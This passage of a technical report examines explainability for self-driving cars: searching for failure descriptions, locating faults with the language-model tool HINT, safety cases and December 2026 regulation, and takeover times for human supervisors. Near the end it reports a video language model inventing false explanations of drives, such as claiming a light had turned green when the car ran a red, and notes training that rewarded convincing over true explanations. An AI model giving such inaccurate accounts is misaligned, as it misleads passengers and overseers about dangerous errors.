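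Their descriptions use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. Its two main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. "Always, from 0 to 0.36 seconds, the other car accelerates hard" is one such statement. The software scores a description φ by simulating events x that match it:

score(φ) = average of p(x) if x ends in a collision, and 0 if it doesn't

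Here p(x) is the probability of those events under a model of normal traffic. A high score means that events fitting the description often lead to a crash and do not depend on very improbable behaviour.

The search starts with 1,000 random descriptions and improves them over 30 rounds. In each round, it keeps some of the better ones, combines parts of others and changes parts at random. This technique is called genetic programming because it imitates breeding and mutation.

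Corso and Kochenderfer tested their method on a left turn across the path of an oncoming car and on a crosswalk with a pedestrian. They compared it with importance sampling, which makes unusual events more frequent in the simulator but does not search for a description of them.

| Situation | Description found | Collisions when it holds | Collisions with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, oncoming car at 10 m/s | The other car accelerates hard for the first 0.36 seconds | 96.8% | 0.8% |
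| Left turn, oncoming car at 29 m/s | The other car signals a turn or brakes hard in the first 0.36 seconds | 16.4% | 0.18% |
| Crosswalk, modest sensor noise | The pedestrian holds a specific, very small acceleration | 100% | 13% |
| Crosswalk, strong sensor noise | The pedestrian holds a specific acceleration, and the sensor misjudges their speed by a constant amount | 100% | 8% |

In a third version of the left turn, the oncoming car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its driver switches on a turn signal but goes straight on. The test car expects it to turn, pulls out and causes a collision in 99.4% of runs. An engineer reading this description can see at once that the planner trusts turn signals too much, since real drivers sometimes leave one on by mistake.

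The crosswalk descriptions are less useful. The first fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 and −0.026 metres per second squared in the two directions, so the pedestrian walks at a nearly constant speed. It is alarming that the car can hit such a pedestrian, but the description covers only one walk across the road and doesn't show which other walks are dangerous. Corso and Kochenderfer also did not test whether people understood the descriptions, so "interpretable" here refers to their form.

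A description is also weaker than a sufficient explanation. The stated aim was to find conditions under which the car always fails, but the score is based on an average. At 29 metres per second, five out of six runs that matched the description ended safely, so something else about those runs must have determined the outcome.

Descriptions are most valuable for testing a repair. Replaying a recorded crash can show only that the car now avoids that crash, but the software can generate hundreds of new scenes that match a description. If 500 such scenes produced no collision, the failure rate under that description would probably be below 0.6%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The engineer should then run the search again, because the repair may have caused failures in other kinds of scenes.

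The test car followed written rules rather than a neural network, so its mistakes were easier to trace. With a learned planner, a description would show which traffic situations cause a crash but not which part of the planner fails. Concept readings from scenes that match the description could suggest where to look.

### From a failing scene to a faulty component

Shaw and colleagues surveyed research on debugging self-driving cars and found little of it. Their search returned 6,641 publications. They screened the 2,000 that the database ranked most relevant and kept 15. Two of these are catalogues of past bugs. Of the other 13, ten are about locating the fault, four about simplifying the failing scene, three about explaining the failure and three about repairing it. Some cover more than one of these tasks.

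The field is probably a little larger than that, because the search ended in February 2025 and the researchers excluded end-to-end systems and any work on explainability that did not deal with failures. They also conclude that few studies address cars already in service, but they put five studies in that group and seven in the group for cars under development, which is only a small difference.

Shaw and colleagues' most convincing finding is the gap between knowing what in a scene triggers a failure and finding its cause in the software. They classify removing obstacles, as in the actual-causality studies, as simplification, which shows what triggers a failure but repairs nothing in the car. Most methods for locating faults identify only a module, a message between modules or a setting. Shaw and colleagues knew of no automated tool that could trace a driving failure to the lines of code responsible,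 although one 2024 method came close by applying a conventional technique inside the module it had identified.

Ordinary debugging tools struggle to locate faults in driving software because they compare the code that runs in passing and failing tests. In a self-driving car, nearly all the modules run all the time, and a bad decision rarely produces an error message. Different faults can also cause the same visible failure. If a car hits the vehicle in front, perception may have missed the vehicle or the controller may have failed to pass on the command to brake. Repairs are seldom small, and in one catalogue of bugs they changed 104 lines of code on average.

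*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool for this missing step. HINT works on Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. One example in the paper is a real bug that stopped a car from overtaking a nearly stationary vehicle despite having enough room. The prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. That module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the fault was in one filter that discarded correct forecasts for nearby vehicles. Developers fixed it by applying the filter only to forecasts of a lane change.

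HINT follows much the same procedure as the team on the track. It lines up the recorded outputs of all the modules and marks the period in which the car broke a requirement. Language models then suggest which module is at fault and check each suggestion against the recording. They assess whether the module's output made sense given its inputs, and whether any oddity caused the failure, resulted from an earlier error, was an attempt to compensate for one, or was a coincidence.

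After picking a module, HINT compares two descriptions of each relevant part. A model uses the design documents, without access to the code, to describe what the part should do. The tool separately uses the code to describe what the part actually does, and marks the code as suspicious where the two descriptions disagree. For real bugs, its top five suggestions included the faulty class (a unit of code) in 77.8% of cases.

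This goes well beyond naming a module, but the evidence for each diagnosis is weaker than a road test would provide. HINT looks for contradictions in a recording and does not change anything to see whether the failure disappears. If the design documents are incomplete, the model guesses what the developers intended, so some mismatches may come from a wrong guess. An engineer should treat the five suggestions as competing hypotheses and test each one by correcting the suspected fault and rerunning the scenario that failed.

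The approach also assumes that a person wrote the faulty behaviour into the code. The missing cyclist input in Motional's planner was a fault of this kind, and a tool that compared the design with the configuration might have caught it. The phantom stopped vehicle was probably a different kind of fault. If it came from weights that the network had learned from 80 hours of driving, there was no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers would have to change the training data or the network and then retest the car.

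## Using explanations as evidence for safety approval

After engineers repair and retest a car, the company still has to persuade outsiders that the car is safe enough for public roads. Explanations can support that case if an assessor can check them.

### How a car gets approval

In Europe and Japan, a government authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a system called type approval. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall if they don't. Some states also require permits for operations such as driverless taxi services, and can suspend these permits.

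Traditional vehicle rules set tests with pass marks, such as a maximum stopping distance. Nobody can write a test for everything a self-driving car might meet, so regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor looks for gaps in the argument and may demand audits or more tests.

### What the rules required in December 2026

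A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two overlapping treaties.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members are expected to start writing some or all of it into their own law, or give written notice of why they decline. They can apply it through self-certification or type approval, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT.

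UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's type approvals. It was not yet in force in December 2026. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

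Both versions rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's papers. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, calls the safety case the regulation's "center of gravity". The car must also carry a data recorder. Neither NHTSA nor Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists explaining individual decisions among the main duties.

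A pending amendment would add a small duty of that kind. If a person asks for control and the car abandons the handover, the car would have to notify them promptly and give the reason. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed this in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Of the rules described here, the European Union's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, comes closest to requiring explanations. The car must record events such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a failure of the driving system, along with the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The performance and recording requirements do not define "reason" or set a test of whether the recorded reason is true. Ordinary stops are not on the list of events, so a car that stopped beside a traffic cone for a non-existent vehicle might not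 record the stop.

The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on cars. Vehicles remain under type-approval law, but the Commission must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including record-keeping and transparency, when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation covers listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, but not driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, but the government planned to bring it fully into effect only in the second half of 2027. It requires a self-driving car to travel safely and legally, lets the government demand information from the company responsible, and creates inspectors to investigate incidents. It imposes no general duty to explain decisions. During the Law Commission's preparatory work, the National Physical Laboratory had gone further, advising that automated decisions "must be explainable" and that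 companies should store key data from before, during and after an accident (quoted by Omeiza and Kunze in *2.8 Explainability*).

US federal law imposes no such duty either, though NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. In July 2026 the agency asked for comments, due by July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on the safety case. California issues permits for testing, deployment and passenger service. State law requires a deployed car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

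Companies can also follow voluntary standards. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a self-driving product should cover. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare that a camera cannot handle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. A company can use explanations as evidence under any of these standards, but none requires the car to produce explanations while it drives.

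| Law or standard | Position in December 2026 | Does it require explanations of decisions? | Does it require recorded data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; each country decides how to apply it | No | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted by the forum; not yet in force | No; a proposal covers abandoned handovers | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Only a recorded reason for listed events | Yes |
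| EU AI Act | Reaches cars only through future vehicle rules | Not directly | Not directly |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, but not fully in effect | No general duty | The government can require information |
| US federal rules | Self-certification; new guidance in preparation | No | Crash reports |
| California | Permits | No | Sensor data from before a collision |
| UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary | No, but they can serve as evidence | Whatever the safety argument needs |

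### What a clean record can prove

The most direct evidence of safety is a long record without failures. If a car fails at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

US traffic crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. If each fatal crash kills one person, a company's cars would have to drive 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their death rate is no higher than average. They would have to drive 500 million to show that it is no more than half the average.

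Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, by far the most in the United States. If none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the human average. If the total has since doubled with no fatal crashes, the upper bound would be about equal to the human average.

Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes that other drivers caused. The human average includes every death, whoever was to blame, so leaving these crashes out of Waymo's record would favour the company. If an assessor counted two of them, the multiplier would rise from 3 to 6.3, roughly doubling the mileage needed.

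The Commission's rules suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a manufacturer can propose another measure. By the same formula, showing that a fleet meets this limit takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 16 hours a day would need just over five years. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 127 million miles equal about 6.4 million hours. Even if no one had died in those hours, the upper bound on the death rate would be almost five times the limit.

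The formula also assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same. A company that retrains its planner or moves to a snowier city has to argue that the miles it drove before the change still count as evidence.

Explanations cannot replace these miles, because knowing why a car made each decision doesn't show how often it will meet a situation it handles badly. Even if a company had a perfectly faithful explanation for every decision in 10 million fatality-free miles, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would still be 30 per 100 million miles, or 25 times the human average.

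More common warning signs give faster results. Researchers tested such indicators on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in work that the Commission presented to the UN group in October 2026. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such indicators are useful for monitoring a fleet, but recognising a crash in a recording is easier than predicting a new car's crash rate.

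### Evidence about the reason for a decision

Explanations can help an assessor decide how widely a test result applies. Under the Commission's rules, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. Suppose a car passes 20 such tests, all at a painted crosswalk. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in tests like these is probably below 15%, but the planner may have learned to stop for the painted crosswalk rather than the pedestrian.

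When the explanation for a stop is a pedestrian, engineers can check it by replaying the tests with the road markings removed, then with the pedestrian removed. If the planner still stops without the markings but drives on without the pedestrian, the assessor has some reason to expect it to stop for pedestrians on unmarked streets too. That evidence comes from the replays rather than the explanation.

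#### Handling a hazard or merely surviving it

The Commission's rules require a car in ordinary traffic to anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists may do and keep its speed changes gentle, and in an emergency to brake or swerve. Because these requirements are separate, a car can avoid every collision and still fall short of the rules, as Motional's test car did when only the backup brake kept it from hitting the cyclist.

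In a safety case, companies usually argue that several layers protect the public. If the planner does not respond to cyclists, the car has one layer of protection for them instead of the two the company claimed, and a single fault in the backup could be fatal.

A concept reading can reveal such a gap, but so can the simpler log that the car must keep of the start of every emergency manoeuvre. Even if the car has no concept layer, an assessor who finds that entry in all 20 cyclist tests can infer that the planner is probably not handling cyclists. A concept reading can help explain why, for instance by suggesting that the planner never registered the cyclist.

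#### Rules about reasons

Some rules concern the basis of a decision as well as its outcome. If a collision will endanger someone whatever the car does, the Commission forbids the software from weighing people by personal characteristics such as age. Such dilemmas are so rare that crash statistics could hardly reveal a breach.

Engineers can test whether a self-driving car's decisions depend on a pedestrian's age by replaying a simulated dilemma with only the pedestrian's apparent age changed. The car's path should stay the same, apart from any difference due to size or walking speed. A concept layer with no entry for age is weaker evidence than this test, because information about age could leak into another concept's value.

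A check of the blind spot raises a similar problem. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should look round to check their blind spots before they move off. An examiner can watch a human turn their head, but a self-driving car that pulls into an empty lane looks the same from outside whether it checked or was lucky. The company can turn the check into a condition that software tests against the log:

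if a lane change starts at time t, then for the whole second before t the sensors covered the blind spot and perception reported it empty

A pass shows that the information was available, but not that the planner used it. To test whether it did, engineers can insert a vehicle into the blind spot in a replay and see whether the planner abandons the lane change. If it does so in all of 300 separate scenes, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for scenes of that kind.

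An assessor would need the company's own logs to check ordinary lane changes. EU law requires the car to keep a record of the start and end of a lane change only if they fall within 30 seconds before an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an abandoned lane change or a trigger of the crash recorder.

### Records for crash investigators

Ordinary crash recorders typically save data only if an impact is severe enough to set off the airbags, according to *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, a guide to the new rules by the British transport research company TRL. They can therefore miss a collision with a pedestrian. The UN's recorder for automated driving should help investigators establish what happened and compare the system's response with what it should have done. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes an April proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven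 seconds after.

Images can show what was in front of the car, but not what the software took it to be. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Explaining why it moved again took internal data. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side and tried to get out of traffic.

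Balcombe (2021) presented part of a solution to a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union. Every driving system would convert its internal model of the road into one standard format, so investigators could read the data from any company's car without learning how its software works. The format would cover only the system's estimate of which objects were around the car, not which of them the planner took into account.

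Omeiza and Kunze describe a way to connect the car's observations with its actions. Omeiza and other researchers built a tree in which each path combines road rules, observations and an action, so an investigator can see which rules and observations go with a manoeuvre. The tree makes responsibility easier to discuss, but if the software builds it separately from the planner, it may not show the real cause of the decision.

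For a planner like the one in CW-Net, the record could hold the concept values of every candidate path, not just the chosen one. Investigators could then work out which concept decided the choice. With 146 candidates, ten concepts, four bytes per value and ten planning cycles a second, 14 seconds of these values would take up about 0.8 megabytes, less than many photographs. The record should also identify the software version and the component that acted. If it also includes the planner's inputs, investigators can rerun the decision with one thing changed.

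EU law allows timestamps to be off by up to a second in either direction, although events with the same timestamp must appear in order. A planner can revise its choice many times in a second, so an investigator would need more precise timestamps to tell whether a concept value rose before or after braking began.

### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to use the concept "Close to cyclist" as a safety monitor. Perception lists the cyclists it has detected. If it lists one near the planned path but the concept value stays low, the planner has probably failed to register the cyclist, and the monitor slows the car. The company might present the following fragment, with invented numbers:

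| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If perception has detected a cyclist near the planned path, either the planner leaves the cyclist enough room or the monitor slows the car in time. |
| Argument | The planner normally handles cyclists itself. If it stops registering them, the monitor notices the mismatch between perception's list and the concept value. |
| Evidence for the planner | Engineers replayed 300 separate encounters with the backup brake switched off. The planner left enough room in 294. |
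| Evidence for the monitor | Engineers removed the planner's cyclist input and replayed the same encounters. The monitor slowed the car in time in all 300. |

The company then calculates the risk that both protections fail. With six failures in 300, the 95% upper bound on the planner's failure rate is about 4%. With none in 300, the bound for the monitor is 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.04%, or one encounter in 2,500.

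An assessor should reject this calculation. The second test measured how well the monitor catches a planner that has lost its cyclist input, but the six failures in the first test may have had other causes. The planner may have registered the cyclist and raised the concept value but still planned a path that passed too close, in which case the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

The assessor would therefore ask what the monitor did in those six encounters. Suppose it slowed the car in two and did nothing in the other four. Both protections would then have failed in 4 of 300 encounters. The upper bound on that rate is about 3%, or one in 33, which is roughly 75 times the company's estimate.

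The monitor can't help if perception misses the cyclist, so another part of the safety case has to cover that failure. The concept value might also respond to painted cycle lanes instead of cyclists. It could then rise when the planner has not registered a cyclist, and stop the monitor from raising an alert. Testing with cyclists on unmarked roads and with empty cycle lanes would show whether the value is responding to the lanes.

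The company could narrow its claim to say that the monitor detects when the planner has lost its cyclist input, which the second test supports. Detecting this fault is still useful, because it went unnoticed in Motional's test car until the researchers investigated the low readings. A separate rule that rejects any path too close to a cyclist could handle the remaining failures.

The concept readings that Kenny and colleagues published are not good enough for this monitor. The F1 score for cyclists was zero, so the monitor would slow the car too often.

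### Should the law require explanations?

At a UN session in 2022, France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the need to check that AI systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*. A few months later, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, told the same UN group that systems containing AI needed transparency at type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

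Japan reopened the question in October 2026 with a paper on end-to-end driving systems. Japan acknowledges that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps, but warns that authorities cannot see how they reach decisions, may struggle to reproduce their behaviour and may not find the root cause of a crash. It wants the UN group to identify the problems, consider special requirements and then amend the rules.

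The main argument for requiring explanations is that testing has limits. No company can drive enough miles to prove a very low death rate before launch, and passing a test doesn't show whether the car will behave well in a slightly different scene. If the law also forbids certain reasons for a decision, an authority needs some way to examine the car's reasons.

Opponents reply that regulations should cover what a car does and leave its design to engineers. In an earlier UN session recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, Russia's expert argued that AI is a design feature of a product, so regulators should not set requirements for it. The same expert said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems, which weakens the argument that performance tests are enough. The suggested remedy was to cover the risks in an audit.

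The Netherlands proposed a version of that remedy in October 2026. Companies would run a management system covering their data, model development, testing and changes. They would not need special tests for AI or a new approval each time they update a model. This would be practical for companies that retrain often. But retraining can change what a concept value responds to, so evidence from explanations would need fresh tests after an update, even without a new approval.

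A stronger objection is that a legal duty could reward convincing explanations over true ones, as NVIDIA's training did when it rewarded only the quality of the text. An authority that judged explanations by reading them would create the same incentive and would favour designs that produce neat explanations, even if another design had fewer crashes.

The UN group is unlikely to require a particular method, because its mandate for the next phase, which runs until January 2029, calls for performance-based, technology-neutral rules. A British paper reports that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment method, and a vague duty to explain would add another such requirement.

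Requiring companies to be able to replay a decision would address most of these concerns. After a crash or during an audit, the company would have to rerun the recorded scene on the same software, reproduce the decision, and show how it changes when the assessor removes an object or alters an input. This is a performance requirement, because it applies equally to a rule-based planner, a concept layer and an end-to-end network. A company that also wanted its car's explanations to count as evidence would have to show that the explanations predict the results of those replays. For some developers, the hardest part would be reproducing the decision at all, which is one of the problems Japan raised.

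## Using explanations while a person supervises the car

In many safety arguments, a human is the last layer of protection. That person may be a safety driver, the owner of a partly automated car, a remote operator or, to a much smaller degree, a robotaxi passenger. An explanation can help them prevent harm only if they see it in time to act.

### How far the car travels while a person reads

A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) travels 45 metres while the person supervising it takes two seconds to read a message and one second to react. Braking hard to a stop, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about another 16 metres, so the message has to appear at least 61 metres before the obstacle.

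Researchers measure takeover time from the car's takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one collection of 520 cases from the research literature, the studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A second collection, of 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, had an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably mostly trained testers watching the road, whereas many research participants were busy with something else.

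| Situation at 15 m/s | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver reacts to a tone | 1 s | 15 m | 31 m |
| Attentive driver reads a short message first | 3 s | 45 m | 61 m |
| Average takeover in the research literature | 2.72 s | 41 m | 57 m |
| The same, plus two seconds of reading | 4.72 s | 71 m | 87 m |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 s | 297 m | 313 m |

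Average takeover times are a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. Suppose the times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds (an invented figure) and follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few drivers are very slow. About 40% of drivers would then need more than the average time to take over, and one in 20 would need more than 5.6 seconds.

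Liang and colleagues report that drivers take over more slowly but better when they have more time, up to a point. In an experiment by Huang and Pitts, drivers given four seconds' notice reacted faster than drivers given seven, but took over less well. A short takeover time can therefore mean that a driver grabbed the wheel before understanding the situation.

Better awareness may not shorten takeovers much either. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situational awareness were quicker to look up and press the switch that returned control. But awareness added little to the prediction of takeover time beyond what the drivers' spare mental capacity already predicted. CW-Net's explanations improved awareness in an online study, but that doesn't show they would speed up a takeover, and reading them uses some of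 that spare capacity.

These figures suggest that a tone or a symbol can prompt an emergency intervention, but an explanation that needs reading and interpreting usually can't. Such an explanation can prompt action when the danger grows slowly or the car has already stopped. Otherwise, it mainly helps by making a person more careful before the next similar situation.

### The safety driver

A safety driver can brake, steer, switch self-driving off, or choose a lower speed before switching it on. CW-Net's readings proved most useful between test runs, when the driver has minutes rather than the perhaps one to three seconds available in an emergency. MIT News introduces the system with a car that brakes in the path of an emergency vehicle, where a person may have to react rapidly. But the benefit it then describes comes on later drives, when a driver who has learned about the cyclist fault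 can reduce speed or take manual control sooner.

Kenny and colleagues are cautious about using CW-Net when drivers must react quickly. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, they describe it on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. They also caution there that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must avoid distracting them. They report no takeover times, so nobody knows whether the display made the safety driver faster or slower in an emergency.

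The best-known failure of this kind of supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking, so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

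A dashboard explanation would not have helped an operator who was looking at a phone, but a sound might have. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour and needed about 27 metres to brake to a stop. If an alarm had sounded when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, a driver who reacted in 1.14 seconds could just have stopped in time, but one who took 2.72 seconds would have hit her before braking. An alarm at 5.6 seconds would have given both drivers enough time, but at that point the software had only an uncertain detection of an object near the road, and a car that sounded an alarm for every such detection would do so constantly.

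Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. In Motional's track tests, an engineer and a researcher rode with the driver, so someone could study the readings while the driver watched the road. A lone safety driver given the same display would have to do both jobs.

### The owner of a partly automated car

An owner has the same pedals and steering wheel as a safety driver but usually less training and more reason to look away. At Level 2, the owner must notice most problems without being asked to take over. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe two 2022 crashes in China in which a car with driver assistance gave no warning before it hit a guardrail or a construction vehicle. They recreated both situations on a test track with two Level 2 car models, and neither model requested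 a takeover in any run.

Some runs did produce other warnings, which Li and colleagues treated as takeover requests. They conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and speed control, and 1.87 seconds for steering. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 62 metres in 4.12 seconds. The figures come from only two young, experienced drivers who knew the procedure, so they cannot establish a minimum for the public. The drivers were also told to take over if a warning sounded and the car did not respond, so they may have spent part of the 4.12 seconds waiting to see what the car would do. Real supervisors also have to judge whether the car will respond, and an explanation could help them decide sooner if it showed at once that the planner had not registered the obstacle.

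At Level 3, the car requests a takeover, and the driver has longer to respond. The simulated car in *Highly automated driving* gave drivers eight seconds, and the one in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, whose drivers could sleep, gave them 30.

When a system drives well for a long time, owners pay less attention, a problem known as automation complacency. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's driver assistance for years. Shanahan bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing that the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. Explaining the planner's decisions could not have helped, because the planner wasn't driving. A display should make it obvious whether the system is on before it explains anything else.

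### The robotaxi passenger

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot steer or brake. In a Waymo car, they can call a support agent or ask the car to pull over. Pulling over safely takes some time, so the request can end a worrying ride but can't prevent a collision two seconds away.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35-mph sign. A Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 and accelerated. The paper suggests that if a car displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a passenger or backup driver might see the error and press an emergency stop button.

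The sign was misread in a real test, but the rescue is hypothetical, because nobody showed passengers the message in the car and measured how many reacted. The example is also a favourable case for explanations, because the danger grows slowly and the message contains a number that a passenger can check against the road outside. If the car gained 2 metres per second every second, it would be doing about 48 mph after the three seconds a passenger needs to read and react, and would take another eight seconds to reach 85 mph.

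The case is weaker evidence that people need the planner's reasons. The Tesla's display already showed the 85-mph limit, which might have been enough to alert an attentive person. An emergency stop in moving traffic also risks a rear-end collision, so a button that cancelled the acceleration would be safer. Most errors are harder for a passenger to recognise because they involve no obviously wrong number.

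#### What a Waymo passenger can find out

Waymo's passenger screen shows the car's route, nearby road users and short messages, such as a notice that the car is yielding to a pedestrian. The screen gives passengers a simple reason for many stops, but they cannot use it to check whether the planner acted on that reason.

Waymo has also worked on a conversational assistant based on Google's Gemini model. In December 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found the assistant's instructions in the code of Waymo's app. Under these instructions, the assistant could adjust the temperature, lighting and music, and answer general questions. It had to keep itself distinct from the driving software and could not explain, confirm or comment on what the car was doing in traffic. The assistant was unreleased at the time, so what riders have encountered since may differ.

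Such a refusal frustrates a passenger who wants to know why the car has stopped, but a chatbot without access to the planner could only guess. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested such guessing by questioning a general video model, Video-LLaVA, about six recorded or simulated drives. When they asked why a car was turning left, the model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic, although it was turning right. In another clip, the car drove through a red light, and the model explained that the light had turned green. An assistant that did this in a taxi would reassure the passenger just when the car had made a dangerous mistake. Fixed messages from the driving software are less flexible but safer, provided they come from the component that made the decision.

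### The remote operator

Remote operators either drive the car or assist it. In remote driving, a person steers the car over a network and needs to react about as fast as someone aboard, even though the network adds a delay. In remote assistance, the car stays in control and a person answers a question or suggests a route. A car that needs assistance has often stopped already, so the person may have tens of seconds or even minutes to respond, though other traffic may be stuck behind it.

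Waymo says its remote assistance agents see live camera views and a model of the car's surroundings, and can answer questions or propose a path, which the car may reject. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for roughly 3,000 cars. These figures give the size of the operation, but not how often a car requests help or how often an agent gives a wrong answer.

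Agents have limited time for each car because each agent serves many cars. If each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents could handle 140 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars could send one about every 21 minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent agents requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The surge of requests caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

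Written explanations may be most useful during a ride when an agent has to help a stopped car. An agent who reads "Stopped: cannot tell whether the parked lorry will move" knows what to look for, instead of having to work out what is wrong from seeing only a stationary car. If that cut the average time to answer a request from 30 seconds to 20, the same staff could handle 50% more requests.

The explanation can also draw the agent's attention away from other hazards. An agent who reads about the lorry may check the lorry, approve a path around it and miss a pedestrian behind it. A company could measure this by giving agents recorded requests, some with a wrong or incomplete reason, and counting the dangerous answers as well as the time saved.

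### What the display should show, and when

In an emergency, an alert should first convey what to do. In the simulator study of sleeping drivers, the alert combined a red steering-wheel symbol, the words "Please take over!", a warning tone and a spoken message giving the time remaining. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous for the last five seconds. The alert gave no reason for the request, which is sensible because a person who has just woken up needs to find the wheel before learning why.

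People can hear a message while looking elsewhere, but speech is slow. At two and a half words a second, the simulator's 15-word spoken message would take six seconds. That is acceptable with 30 seconds left, but the car in the 15-metres-per-second example would travel 90 metres in that time. People recognise a symbol faster, but only if they already know it, and few would understand one for "the planner has not registered the cyclist". Words are best suited to explanations that can wait until the car has stopped or the manoeuvre is over.

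When an obstacle suddenly appears, the car should brake first and explain afterwards, so that the person knows what happened and can decide whether to keep self-driving on. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that the car should explain itself within milliseconds, but nobody can read a message that quickly, even though software can display one.

#### Percentages or plain statements

CW-Net's dashboard showed percentages because Kenny and colleagues considered them easier to interpret. The study they cite for this, by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, offers little support for the choice, since it found that people reason better about risk with counts, such as "10 out of 1,000", than with percentages.

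When the display shows a percentage, the driver also has to decide whether it matters. In the cyclist tests, the driver needed several runs to notice that a percentage had failed to rise. A cyclist monitor like the one in the safety-case example could display the mismatch in words, such as "Cyclist detected, planner not responding", which a driver could understand much sooner.

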